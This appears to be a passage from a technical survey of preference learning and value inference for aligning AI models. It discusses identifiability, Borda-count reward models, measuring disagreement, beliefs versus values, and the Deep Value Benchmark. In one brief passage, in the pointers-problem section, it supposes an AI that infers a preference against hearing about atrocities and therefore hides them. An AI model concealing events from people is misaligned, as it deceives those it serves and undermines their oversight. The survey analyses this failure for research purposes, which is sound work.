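All these methods start from comparisons between replies. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) instead infers the vector from survey answers, on the theory that values carry over from one task to another better than opinions of particular replies do. It uses data from 5,652 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey, who each answered about 130 questions, and rewrites their answers as statements such as "religion is important in my life". An encoder combines the embeddings of the statements a person chose into a distribution over 32 numbers. Training includes the swap loss, and a further 100 steps of fitting adjust each person's vector to their own answers.

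Another network converts the vector into a change to the internal activations of the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, making its answers more like that person's. The language model itself stays the same, and the prompt does not have to list the person's answers.

Before any steering, a respondent's 32 numbers predicted 78.9 per cent of the answers that Xu and colleagues had held back, compared with 72.7 per cent for an average vector and 70.2 per cent for another respondent's vector. The gain of 6.2 points over the average is the fairer measure of what knowing the person adds, because a stranger's vector can mislead. On PrimeX, an American survey, the model used people's answers to 18 abstract questions about the world, such as whether it is safe, to predict their opinions on other subjects. The gain over an average vector was only 1.8 points. LoRe, which Xu and colleagues ran as a comparison,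 gained 1.0. Values may carry over between tasks, but on this evidence they do little to improve predictions. Other tests are less favourable still, including a replication that found no benefit from person-specific terms. An average gain can also hide poorer accuracy for people with uncommon preferences.

VISTA can also choose which questions to ask. After each answer, it picks the question that should be most informative about the answers it has to predict, and it stops when the expected benefit becomes small. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after an average of 8.1 of 131 questions, by which point it had recovered 94 per cent of the gain available from the full questionnaire. A standard adaptive test, which scores each respondent on a single trait, recovered less than half. On PrimeX, VISTA needed a quarter of the questions to recover 62.5 per cent of the gain.

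Eight answers, nearly all between two options, cannot determine 32 independent numbers, so most of the gain on the World Values Survey must come from a few directions. The main direction in which the steering differed between people ran from religious, traditional and anti-immigration views to their opposites, much like the traditional–secular axis of Inglehart and Welzel's map. New respondents' positions on this axis, estimated from the steered model's answers, had a correlation of 0.73 with their actual positions.

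Xu and colleagues chose 32 through an automated search that tried three sizes and varied other settings at the same time, so the number is not an estimate of how many values people have.

| Size of vector | Runs | Successful runs | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 2 | 0.030 |
| 32 | 3 | 3 | 0.040 |
| 64 | 6 | 4 | 0.046 |

They chose 32 because it was the only size at which every run succeeded, although the best single run used 16. Nine of the 15 runs succeeded, and at that rate three successes in a row would happen by luck about one time in five. The losses are also surprisingly low. An average loss of 0.04 per answer would require at least 94 per cent of predictions to be correct, but only 78.9 per cent were correct on the final test, so the search and the final test cannot have measured the same thing on the same scale.

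### Parameters with meanings fixed in advance

In all these models, researchers interpret the coordinates after training, if at all. Behavioural economists often work the other way round and write down what each parameter means before they see any choices. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, do this for choices about money. A participant picks one of two ways to pay themselves and another player, who has no say. One version of their formula gives an option that pays the chooser s and the other player o the utility

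U = V_self s^γ + V_other o^γ − α max(o − s, 0)^γ − β max(s − o, 0)^γ

V_self is self-interest, V_other is altruism, α is envy (the dislike of being behind) and β is guilt (the dislike of being ahead). The exponent γ allows large amounts to count for more or less than proportionally. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing one option over the other are the difference in utility divided by a "temperature" that represents randomness.

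Suppose that γ, the temperature and V_self are all 1, V_other (altruism) is 0.2, α is 0.1 and β (guilt) is 0.3. The chooser can take 5 and leave the other player 1, which has a utility of 4.0, or split the money 3 and 3, which has a utility of 3.6. She takes the larger share with probability 0.60. Raising either her guilt to 0.5 or her altruism to 0.6 lowers this probability to 0.40. To tell the two motives apart, we can give her 1 in either case and let her decide whether the other player gets 4 or 2. Guilt doesn't affect this choice because she gets less than the other player either way. She picks the generous option with probability 0.55 if her guilt was raised and 0.73 if her altruism was raised. Stanley and colleagues drew all payoffs at random from 1 to 5 to include many such contrasts.

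A probability distribution over these parameters represents what an observer believes about a chooser. After each choice, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every parameter setting by the probability of that choice under that setting. In simulations, the observers' estimates of altruism correlated at 0.89 with the true values after 24 choices. In the experiments with people, most participants put some weight on a stranger's payoff but about nine times as much on their own. They also disliked being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of the usual finding.

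Giving coordinates fixed meanings removes much of the ambiguity that learned coordinates have. In PReF, mixing the base rewards together and adjusting everyone's weights to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged. In the economic model, altruism always multiplies the other player's payoff, so it cannot be swapped with envy. Only the overall scale is undetermined, and Stanley and colleagues fixed it with a small penalty. This works because the experimenters know each payoff exactly, whereas nobody has an equally direct measure of how candid a chatbot's reply is.

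The parameter names can still mislead if the formula omits a motive. Stanley and colleagues point out that if a model has no term for altruism, concern for others will be mistaken for a dislike of inequality. To reduce this risk, they compared 526 formulas and chose one with seven parameters. All of these formulas depend only on who receives what, so someone who shares to protect her reputation could still look like an altruist.

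## What choice data can and cannot determine

More answers would improve PReF's estimate of a new user's weights, but some questions about a person's values could not be answered however many choices that person made. A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would leave only one possible value for it.

The Bradley–Terry model already has two small ambiguities. Adding 10 to every reply's score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so choices cannot show whether the replies are all good or all bad. The unit of the scores is also arbitrary, because doubling both a person's weights and the temperature, the measure of randomness in Stanley and colleagues' model, leaves every choice probability unchanged. Someone with strong concerns who chooses erratically therefore looks the same as someone with mild concerns who chooses consistently. Most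 models set the temperature to 1 for everybody, so any difference in consistency appears as a difference in how much people care.

### Rotating the axes

The axes themselves are a larger problem. Let the columns of a matrix V be the K directions that a model uses as dimensions, so that a reply with embedding h gets the score h·(Vw) from a person with weights w. For any invertible K × K matrix R,

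(VR)(R⁻¹w) = V(RR⁻¹)w = Vw

Replacing V by VR and w by R⁻¹w therefore leaves all scores and predictions unchanged. Statisticians call this a rotation, although R may also stretch the axes or change the angles between them.

In the example of Ana and Ben, the two axes could be the sum of candour and kindness and their difference (candour minus kindness), instead of the two qualities themselves. R would then have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1).

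| | Candour and kindness | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reply X | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Reply Y | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Ana's weights | (1, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Ben's weights | (0.2, 1.4) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Ana's scores for X and Y | 2.0 and 0.5 | 2.0 and 0.5 |
| Ben's scores for X and Y | 0.4 and 1.4 | 0.4 and 1.4 |

Because the scores are unchanged, Ana's and Ben's probabilities of picking X are unchanged too, as they would be for any other pair of replies. But the two columns describe Ana and Ben differently. In the first, both like both qualities but differ in emphasis. In the second, they nearly agree on one dimension and have opposite preferences on the other. A finding that people share one value and are polarized over another can therefore depend on the choice of axes. Enough varied comparisons do determine Vw, the overall direction of each person's preferences, because it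 is the same in both columns.

Cui and Xu (2026) point out in *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* that R has K² free entries, so at least K² constraints are needed to fix the axes. That means 4 constraints for the Ana and Ben example and 361 for Schwartz's 19 values. Principal component analysis constrains the axes by keeping them at right angles and ordering them by variance. Exploratory factor analysis often constrains them by assuming that the factors are uncorrelated. Thurstone objected in 1947 that this assumption was as unnecessary for mental traits as for height and weight.

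Survey researchers more often fix some loadings at zero, which assumes that they know which items a value does not affect. The position of the zeros matters as well as their number. Three uncorrelated factors require at least three zeros. But suppose a researcher assumes that item 1 does not depend on factor 1, and that item 2 does not depend on factors 2 or 3. Factors 2 and 3 then have identical patterns of zeros, so rotating the axes of those two factors violates no constraint. When factors may be correlated, Cui and Xu prove that each of the K factors needs at least K − 1 items that do not load on it, and extra zeros on other factors cannot make up for a shortage. Schwartz's questionnaire easily meets this condition. It assigns each of its 57 items to one of 19 values, so each value has 54 items that do not load on it, and only 18 are needed. The extra zeros are useful because the data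 can contradict them, whereas a minimal set only picks one set of axes from many that fit equally well.

A "pure" item, which depends on a single factor, is an especially convenient constraint. For choices between replies, the equivalent would be a pair that differs only in one attribute, such as candour. PrefPalette rewrites Reddit comments to produce such pairs, but they fix the axis only to the extent that the rewriting leaves other attributes unchanged.

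Sign constraints rule out some axes. LoRe's weights cannot be negative, which excludes the sum and difference axes because one of Ben's weights on them is −0.6. This constraint assumes that nobody wants less of any dimension, so a dislike of jokes would need its own dimension. It still allows other axes, such as Ana's and Ben's own scoring rules, which give them weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Those are also the sparsest possible weights for the two of them, so a method that looks for sparse weights would choose these axes, even though neither is candour or kindness. Varimax, the best-known method of this kind, usually works on the loadings rather than the weights, rotating the axes until each has a few large loadings and many near zero. Rohe and Zeng showed in 2023 that varimax recovers the right axes if the factors are uncorrelated and their distributions meet mild assumptions. It is a reasonable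 choice if each value affects only a few items.

The remaining option is to use labels from outside the choice data, for instance by having people or a language model score each reply for candour. These scores determine the candour axis directly, but they may partly reflect something that tends to accompany candour, such as brevity.

Fixing the axes still leaves the distribution of people along them unknown. Variational preference learning and many survey models assume it is normal. *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* (Cui and Xu, 2026) drops this assumption for models of yes-or-no answers. It shows that almost any set of loadings has others arbitrarily close to it that produce exactly the same data when paired with a different distribution of people. As questions are added, this ambiguity shrinks faster than any inverse power of their number, but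 the proof leaves its constants unspecified, so it doesn't establish how many questions are enough. If each person answers a fixed number of questions, the usual joint estimates of loadings and person vectors keep some error however many people take part.

### One score for many people

A standard reward model avoids all of this by having no person vectors. It is natural to read its score for a reply as an average of what people want. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that it is something else. The scores rank options by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average, over all the options in the set, of the share of people who would choose it:

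Borda(a) = (1/n) Σ_b P(a over b)

where n is the number of options and the comparison of a with itself counts as a tie, ½.

The proof is short. When the Bradley–Terry model fits as well as it can, the slope of the error with respect to each score s_a is zero, which means that

Σ_b σ(s_a − s_b) = Σ_b P(a over b)

The right-hand side is n times the Borda count. The left-hand side has the form Σ_b σ(t − s_b) with t = s_a, which always rises with t. So of any two options, the one with the higher score also has the higher Borda count. The result assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs and a separate, unrestricted score for each option. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to Zermelo's work on chess.

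Siththaranjan and colleagues give a case with three options in which everyone always picks the option that is worth more to them, but ranking the options by Borda count gives a different order from ranking them by average value.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Worth to 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Worth to 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
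| Average worth | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Option A has by far the highest average, and 60 per cent of people choose it over each alternative. But 90 per cent choose B over C, which raises B's Borda count to (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores put B about 0.15 ahead of A, so the model predicts that 54 per cent of people would choose B over A, but only 40 per cent do.

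B leads only because the data include C. If they contained only A and B, A would come first, and if they contained five paraphrases of C, B's lead would grow. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular danger with language models, which readily produce many versions of the same answer. The ranking can also change with the mix of comparisons, even if the options stay the same. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which raising one reply's share of the sampled alternatives from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data. Developers can also change the rule unintentionally. Many replace each split vote with the majority's choice before training, and according to Halpern and colleagues this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests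 they win. In the table, that would put A back in first place.

Whether the average is the better target depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on pooled choices would teach the chatbot to leave the grants out, which would greatly harm the few who need them. But they also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count favours options that many people find acceptable. Shirali and colleagues object that this can favour mediocre options. In their example, one third of readers strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average score but the highest Borda count, although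 they win only 50.3 per cent of their comparisons with each alternative.

If the value people place on each option varies randomly and in the same way for every option, the two rankings agree. But in general, no method can recover the average from anonymous choices. Suppose option A is worth 0 to everybody. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest. Choices between A and B split 50–50 in both populations, but B's average worth is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Shirali and colleagues show that a partial correction towards the average is possible if each comparison is paired with another by the same person.

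### What a 50–50 split can mean

Both halves of those populations had firm preferences. A split can also arise when nobody does, and Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly how much of this anonymous choices leave open. They assume that each person, faced with A and B, has some probability of preferring A, some of preferring B, and some of having no strict preference. People in the third state who have to choose toss a fair coin. Let m be a person's probability of preferring A minus their probability of preferring B. Three quantities then describe the population's response to a question:

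- μ, the average of m, is the average direction of preference.
- τ, the variance of m between people, is the lasting disagreement.
- α is the average probability of having no strict preference.

The share of forced choices that go to A is (1 + μ)/2, so these choices determine μ but not α or τ. For a given μ, all non-negative values of α and τ that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ² produce the same data. When μ is zero, for example, α and τ can both be zero, or either one can be 1 while the other is zero.

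| World | τ | α | Choices for A | Same person gives different answers when asked twice | Abstentions if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a strict preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Averaging makes sense in the first world and personalization in the second, but in the third a developer can learn nothing from the choice. Distinguishing all three requires both asking people the same question twice, which identifies the second world, and letting them abstain, which identifies the third.

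Repeated questions measure τ through a simple identity. Let D_diff be the probability that two different people give different answers, and D_same the probability that one person does when asked twice. Then

D_diff − D_same = τ/2

In a large population made up half of people like Ana and half of people like Ben, two different people disagree about replies X and Y with probability 0.496, and one person asked twice chooses differently with probability 0.346. The gap of 0.15 gives a τ of 0.30. The pooled figure of 54 per cent for X is, on its own, consistent with any τ from 0 to 0.99.

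The identity assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, given whatever is stable about that person. If someone remembers their first answer and repeats it, wavering will look like lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues' formula also requires about 15,000 repeated pairs of answers to classify one question correctly with 95 per cent confidence, when τ and α are at least 0.1 from the dividing lines. Such guarantees are conservative, and the paper's simulations, with worlds further apart, used at most 64 pairs. But Community Alignment's overlapping prompts may have only ten judges each. In practice, researchers would have to combine many questions, which means assuming a model of how the questions are related.

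The variance τ is also not yet a measure of values. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree consistently because they read the instructions differently. In addition, α lumps together ties, refusals and options that people find impossible to compare.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, can estimate disagreement from anonymous choices despite the theorem because it assumes a particular shape for the variation and compares many pairs. It gives each reply a mean and a variance instead of a single score, and one version uses Thurstone's law with the correlation set to zero. The researchers tested it on HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The replies explained 0.89 of the variation in the helpfulness data and 0.77 in the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 in the two combined,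 so the method detected the mixture without data on which annotators had which instructions. However, it cannot separate disagreement between people from one person's inconsistency, because both add to the variance.

Whether annotators have stable preferences matters for models with person vectors. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators often express no genuine preference in their responses for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a chatbot with a reward model. It says researchers should check whether annotators' preferences are stable before personalizing anything. With PRISM and Community Alignment, researchers can check whether one person's answers to different questions are consistent, but that is weaker evidence than answers to the same question asked twice.

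### The same values with different beliefs

Even a firm and lasting preference may reflect what a person believes as much as what they value. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot that has to reach a treasure quickly on a grid. People who share this goal compare two partial routes, a short one that ends at the left edge and another that takes twice as long. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end prefers the longer route, while someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right beside the treasure, prefers the short one.

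A model that assumes everyone knows how the grid works would misread the second person. If the grid does not in fact wrap around, the only way to explain the choice is that the left edge is rewarding in itself. Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring each partial route as

r(step 1) + r(step 2) + … + V(end point)

where r is the reward for each step and V is the person's own estimate, right or wrong, of what will follow. Given choices between all possible partial routes, they prove that any r and V that explain the choices must contain an r that ranks complete futures as the person does. The mistaken belief goes into V. The proof requires that people judge every route by the future they imagine from its end point, and that the starting point has no permanent effect on that future. It also relies on routes having steps and end points, which a single choice between two chatbot replies does not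 offer.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found that changing what people believed about an AI agent's abilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. In their example, a car can take a quick road along a cliff or a slower one inland. A person who cares a great deal about safety might still choose the cliff road if they think the car drives perfectly. A value model would wrongly infer from that choice that the person cares more about speed.

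Economists have known the general problem for decades. In the standard theory, a person values a bet by multiplying the worth of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, shows that the two parts of each product can trade places. If μ(s) is the person's probability for state s and u_s is how they value money in that state, then any other probabilities μ′(s) will explain every choice equally well, together with

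u′_s = (μ(s) / μ′(s)) u_s

As with rotation, a change in the probabilities can cancel a change in the utilities. His example is a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90 per cent chance of recovery. If money is worth six times as much to her when he recovers, because they can enjoy it together, she must think the chance is 60 per cent. Leonard Savage, who founded much of the theory, called the problem serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

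Tsakas's solution is to ask her about something else, in which she has no stake. Suppose she knows that her husband has an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo, and she cares only about whether he recovers. If she bets on whether he received the drug, and the bets pay out only if he recovers, then she is comparing amounts of money in the same state, so we can infer a probability from her answers. Suppose her answers imply a 60 per cent chance that he had the drug if he recovered and a 20 per cent chance if he did not. These fit the overall 50 per cent only if she gives recovery a 75 per cent chance. By Bayes' rule, she then gives recovery a 90 per cent chance with the drug and 60 per cent with the placebo, so 60 per cent was her belief before anyone mentioned a trial. This method assumes that she does not care about the drug itself, which is much easier to defend than assuming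 that money is always worth the same to her.

Nobody has an equally neat method for chatbot replies. Suppose one annotator gives accuracy a weight of 2 and another gives it a weight of 1, but the first is always half as confident about which reply is accurate. Their choices will match on every pair. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that a person's values can be inferred from their feedback, up to a known ambiguity, if everything about how they form beliefs is known in advance, which it rarely is for real annotators.

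### The pointers problem

The woman in the insurance example will at least find out whether her husband recovers, but people also care about things they will never observe. John Wentworth (2020) points out in *The Pointers Problem* that we don't experience trees or other people's happiness directly, but infer them from what we see and hear, as parts of a model of the world. These are also latent variables, but in the person's model rather than the researcher's. Wentworth argues that human values are mostly about such variables. A parent wants her child to be happy, not just to seem happy. But she can only act on her estimate, so her choices reveal what she does when she thinks her child is happy.

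In his example, an AI learns what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds. In one world, a genocide happens in a country that the news ignores. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as one without a genocide. In another world, the news covers the killing, and the person ranks that world low. Either a preference against genocide or a preference against hearing about it would explain these rankings. An AI that settled on the second explanation would try to hide such events.

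Choices cannot reveal how much weight people give a value if the options never differ on it. If every chatbot reply is secular, for example, the data fit any weight on a preference for secular answers. Researchers can estimate that weight by writing new pairs in which only one reply is secular. Most people also care to some extent about strangers they will never affect. Their real decisions cannot show how much, because none of their options changes what happens to those strangers. Researchers can still ask hypothetical questions about such cases.

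Other values concern things that do not exist. Suppose a woman burns incense to please the ghosts of her ancestors, and an AI whose model of the world has no ghosts is trying to help her. The AI would share her mistakes if it adopted her model, but its own model contains nothing that corresponds to what she cares about. It has to work out what, if anything, her idea of a ghost points to. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem and regards it as the main conceptual obstacle to alignment.

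That may overstate the practical difficulty. As he says, many variables have obvious counterparts. Trees form such a regular pattern that even an alien with a very different model of the world would probably notice them. People who stop believing in ghosts still care about their families, so one missing variable need not change the others. It is harder to say what the AI should do about the incense because, as with the two neighbours at the bakery, her purchases alone would not show whether she burns it for the ghosts, out of custom or because she likes the smell.

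## Telling values apart from surface features

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman who always chooses doctors who explain her treatment options at length, even if she has to wait longer for an appointment. By coincidence, they have all been family doctors. An AI assistant could misread her choices as a preference for family doctors, when she cares about autonomy and so wants to understand her options. Both explanations fit her record equally well, but they lead to different recommendations when she needs a specialist. Rotating a model's axes, by contrast, changes none of its predictions.

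Suppose the doctors she passed over were all specialists who explained little. Her choices then all have the same difference vector, and they determine only the sum of her two weights. If that sum is 4, the possibilities include these:

| Weight on explaining | Weight on family doctors | Probability of her recorded choice | Probability of picking a specialist who explains over a family doctor who does not |
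|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A model with a penalty on large weights would still choose one answer. It would split the credit equally if both factors changed the embedding by the same amount. If a doctor's specialty changed the embedding twice as much as explaining did, specialty would get four-fifths of the credit, and the model would predict only an 8 per cent chance that the patient chooses the specialist who explains. That split would come from the embedding, because the patient's choices contain no evidence about which factor mattered.

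### Every combination has to occur

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, adapt a condition from causal inference that would rule out such cases. They call it latent positivity. If x stands for the relevant factors of the prompt, and z and z′ for those of the two replies, it requires

0 < P(x, z, z′) < 1 for every x, z and z′

Every combination of the underlying factors must be able to occur in the data. The factors must also include everything about the texts that affects people's scores, and nothing unobserved can influence both which pair a person sees and which reply they prefer. Under these assumptions, the expected choice on a new pair equals the average choice on observed pairs with the same factors.

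The patient's record does not meet the condition because it contains only two of the four possible kinds of doctor. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and a weighted sum can be recovered under weaker ones. If she had also chosen between a family doctor who explains and one who does not, three kinds of doctor would be enough to determine both weights. The prediction about the fourth kind, a specialist who explains, would then depend on the effects of the two factors being additive. It could be wrong if, for example, she values long explanations only from a doctor who knows her history.

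Correlated factors cause problems even when they don't overlap perfectly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took replies from UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores truthfulness and instruction-following separately. They generated choices from a formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three-quarters, then trained Bradley–Terry reward models on only the texts and choices. The table shows how accurately these models predicted new choices when the two factors were correlated as in training and when they were negatively correlated.

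| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation between the factors can explain only about half of the ten-point gap in the last row, since the model trained on uncorrelated factors also lost nearly five points. Held-out accuracy usually won't reveal this effect, because test choices usually come from the same source as the training choices, and accuracy on those hardly changed. A correlation of 0.6 is realistic, since the two factors have a correlation of 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole.

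Values and surface features can also become entangled when people write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, may ask about specialized topics, receive replies full of jargon and prefer them, so a model could wrongly learn that people in general prefer jargon. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated an extreme version with HH-RLHF, in which everyone judging helpfulness saw one type of prompt and everyone judging harmlessness saw another. When they switched the prompt types, all three reward models they tested fell below 55 per cent accuracy. Mixing the prompt types during training helped all three. A design that discouraged the model from encoding the prompt type helped further, but it could not make up for a complete lack of overlap between the two groups' prompts.

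More data of the same kind may not help. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier theoretical work showing that reliance on surface features can persist with unlimited data. This can happen only if the model's formula for choice is not exactly right or the factors do not vary separately. Otherwise, unlimited choices would give a weight of zero to a feature that nobody cared about.

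Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of replies that differ only in surface features. Each reply wins half the time, so training pushes the weight on those features towards zero. For the patient, a tie would pair a family doctor with a specialist who explains things equally well. But calling this a tie assumes that she doesn't care about the doctor's specialty, which is what is in doubt. Moya and colleagues make their ties by altering a preferred reply, without asking anyone to compare the two versions. This is reasonable for a feature that developers have already decided to ignore, but researchers who want to know what someone values would have to ask that person to compare the pair.

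### The Deep Value Benchmark

Ashkinaze and colleagues built their benchmark to test whether language models attribute preferences to a value or to a surface feature when the two always occur together. They took six values from the moral duties described by the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as honesty and not harming others, and five from Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o proposed the surface features as pairs of opposites, such as formal and informal address. The researchers kept 20 pairs that crowdworkers rated as shallow, favouring those that seemed evenly balanced and widely applicable.

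In one test, a user repeatedly chooses between two AI assistants for legal work. The chosen assistant always avoids harm and gives frequent updates, while the rejected one corrects past errors and gives updates only when necessary. The test question then swaps the update frequency, so the assistant that avoids harm gives few updates and the one that corrects errors gives many. A language model predicts which one the user will choose, and its score is the share of tests in which it picks the option with the user's apparent value, here avoiding harm.

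The benchmark has 400 combinations of values, features and settings. Each combination is tested with 5, 20 and 40 examples, with ten questions for each number of examples, which makes 12,000 questions in all. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta produced 104,725 usable answers.

Three studies with people checked the materials:

- In the first, 28 people rated whether pairs of options reflected deep values or shallow preferences. For the selected features and the values, 91 per cent of their ratings were correct, leaving out neutral ones.
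- In the second, 20 people learned which value a user preferred and predicted the user's choice correctly in 182 of 200 trials, or 91 per cent.
- In the third, 21 people matched options with their intended value and feature in 205 of 210 trials, or 98 per cent.

These results suggest that the options express what they are supposed to. But nobody in these studies had to infer a value from a user's past choices, so there is no human score to compare with the models'.

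The models averaged 0.30, and all scored below 0.5. The table also includes follow-up tests on a smaller sample, in which Ashkinaze and colleagues either told the models to follow "the user's underlying values and not their shallow preferences" or asked them to reason step by step.

| Model | Standard prompt | Told to follow values | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
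| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| All models | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Larger models scored slightly lower overall, but the smaller model scored higher in only three of five comparisons within a family. Scores depended more on the value than on the model's size. Tradition scored 0.51 and universalism 0.42, while honesty and self-improvement had the lowest scores. Models were more likely to follow values they rated as unusual and distinctive, though this analysis was exploratory.

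### What a score below one half means

The number of examples made almost no difference, as one would expect. If a user has chosen harm avoidance and frequent updates together 40 times, a preference for either one would predict all 40 choices. By Bayes' rule, the choices then don't change the relative probabilities of the two explanations. A model can distinguish them only by its prior assumptions about what users tend to care about.

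The score does not measure how strong those assumptions are, either. Suppose a model assigns the value explanation a probability of 0.45 in every test. It scores 0 if it always gives the more likely answer, but 0.45 on average if it samples answers in proportion to their probabilities.

Attributing a choice to surface features may also be a sensible guess. Nearly everyone would want a legal assistant both to avoid harm and to correct its errors, but people differ in how often they like to hear from one. The wording of the options may also have encouraged this reading, because Ashkinaze and colleagues told the language model that wrote them never to name the values but let it name the surface features. They acknowledge that predicting the value-aligned choice is not always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw scores.

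The results with the explicit instruction weaken this objection, however. Even when the models were told what to do if values and shallow preferences conflicted, the average rose only to 0.33. The models could recognize the values well enough, since they predicted the choice correctly 95 per cent of the time when told which value a user preferred. They seem to have difficulty working out from the examples which value is involved, or deciding that this value is the "underlying" concern rather than the wish for frequent updates.

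The benchmark also gave models no way to answer that the evidence was insufficient. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) asked newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, questions that a person's stated rankings could not settle. When neither of two bundles of items was clearly better, the models almost always favoured the one with the top-ranked item, usually without mentioning that this was an assumption. Adding a "not enough information" option helped on some tasks, but on one it led Claude to choose that option even when the rankings settled the question. An abstention option would therefore make the benchmark easier to interpret, but it would not remove every bias.

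I take the 0.30 as evidence about what these models assume by default, and much weaker evidence about whether they can represent values.

The default toward surface explanations still matters for methods that ask a language model to explain someone's choices, such as value profiles and inverse constitutional AI. If the examples are ambiguous, the model may give the surface explanation and never mention the value. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication on models released that year, so it is unclear whether current models share this tendency.

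### What differences between annotators can settle

Other patients' choices could improve the guess about the woman and her doctors. If most people who like long explanations choose specialists who give them, she probably would too, although her own weights would remain undetermined. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about what can be established from differences between people. They call a factor spurious if it affects annotators' scores without reflecting the preferences that developers want to capture.

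Annotator k's score for a text with n latent factors Z is the usual weighted sum plus noise, R_k = W_k · Z + noise, and some of the weights in W_k are zero. The theorem shows that unlimited data can identify the factors that every annotator uses, as a group, under four technical assumptions:

- The distribution of an annotator's scores determines its parameters, as it does with normally distributed noise.
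- The texts vary enough to provide n linearly independent lists of factors.
- The annotators vary enough to provide n linearly independent lists of weights.
- Among annotators who use the same factors, the weights vary freely, so the chance that they satisfy any particular linear equation, such as one weight being exactly twice another, is zero.

The proof relies on sparsity. Suppose one annotator's score is 2 × honesty + length and another's is honesty + humour. A rotation could replace the honesty axis with "honesty plus length". The second annotator would then need a weight of −1 on length to cancel the length in the new axis, making three nonzero weights instead of two. The method rules this axis out because it allows each annotator no more nonzero weights than they really have. If everyone used both honesty and safety, though, the model could still mix those two, so the theorem separates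 the shared factors from the rest without identifying each shared factor.

Ng and colleagues conclude that the shared factors are the non-spurious ones by also requiring that every annotator use all the non-spurious factors and that no spurious factor affect every annotator.

Both conditions are doubtful for values. People differ in what they value, so a concern that matters only to religious annotators would fail the first condition, and the method would discard it along with the surface features. The second condition fails if everyone responds to formatting, even if some people prefer lists and others prose, because a negative weight still counts as using the factor. One annotator who was completely indifferent to formatting would be enough to satisfy this condition, but with real data it is hard to tell a weight of zero from a very small one.

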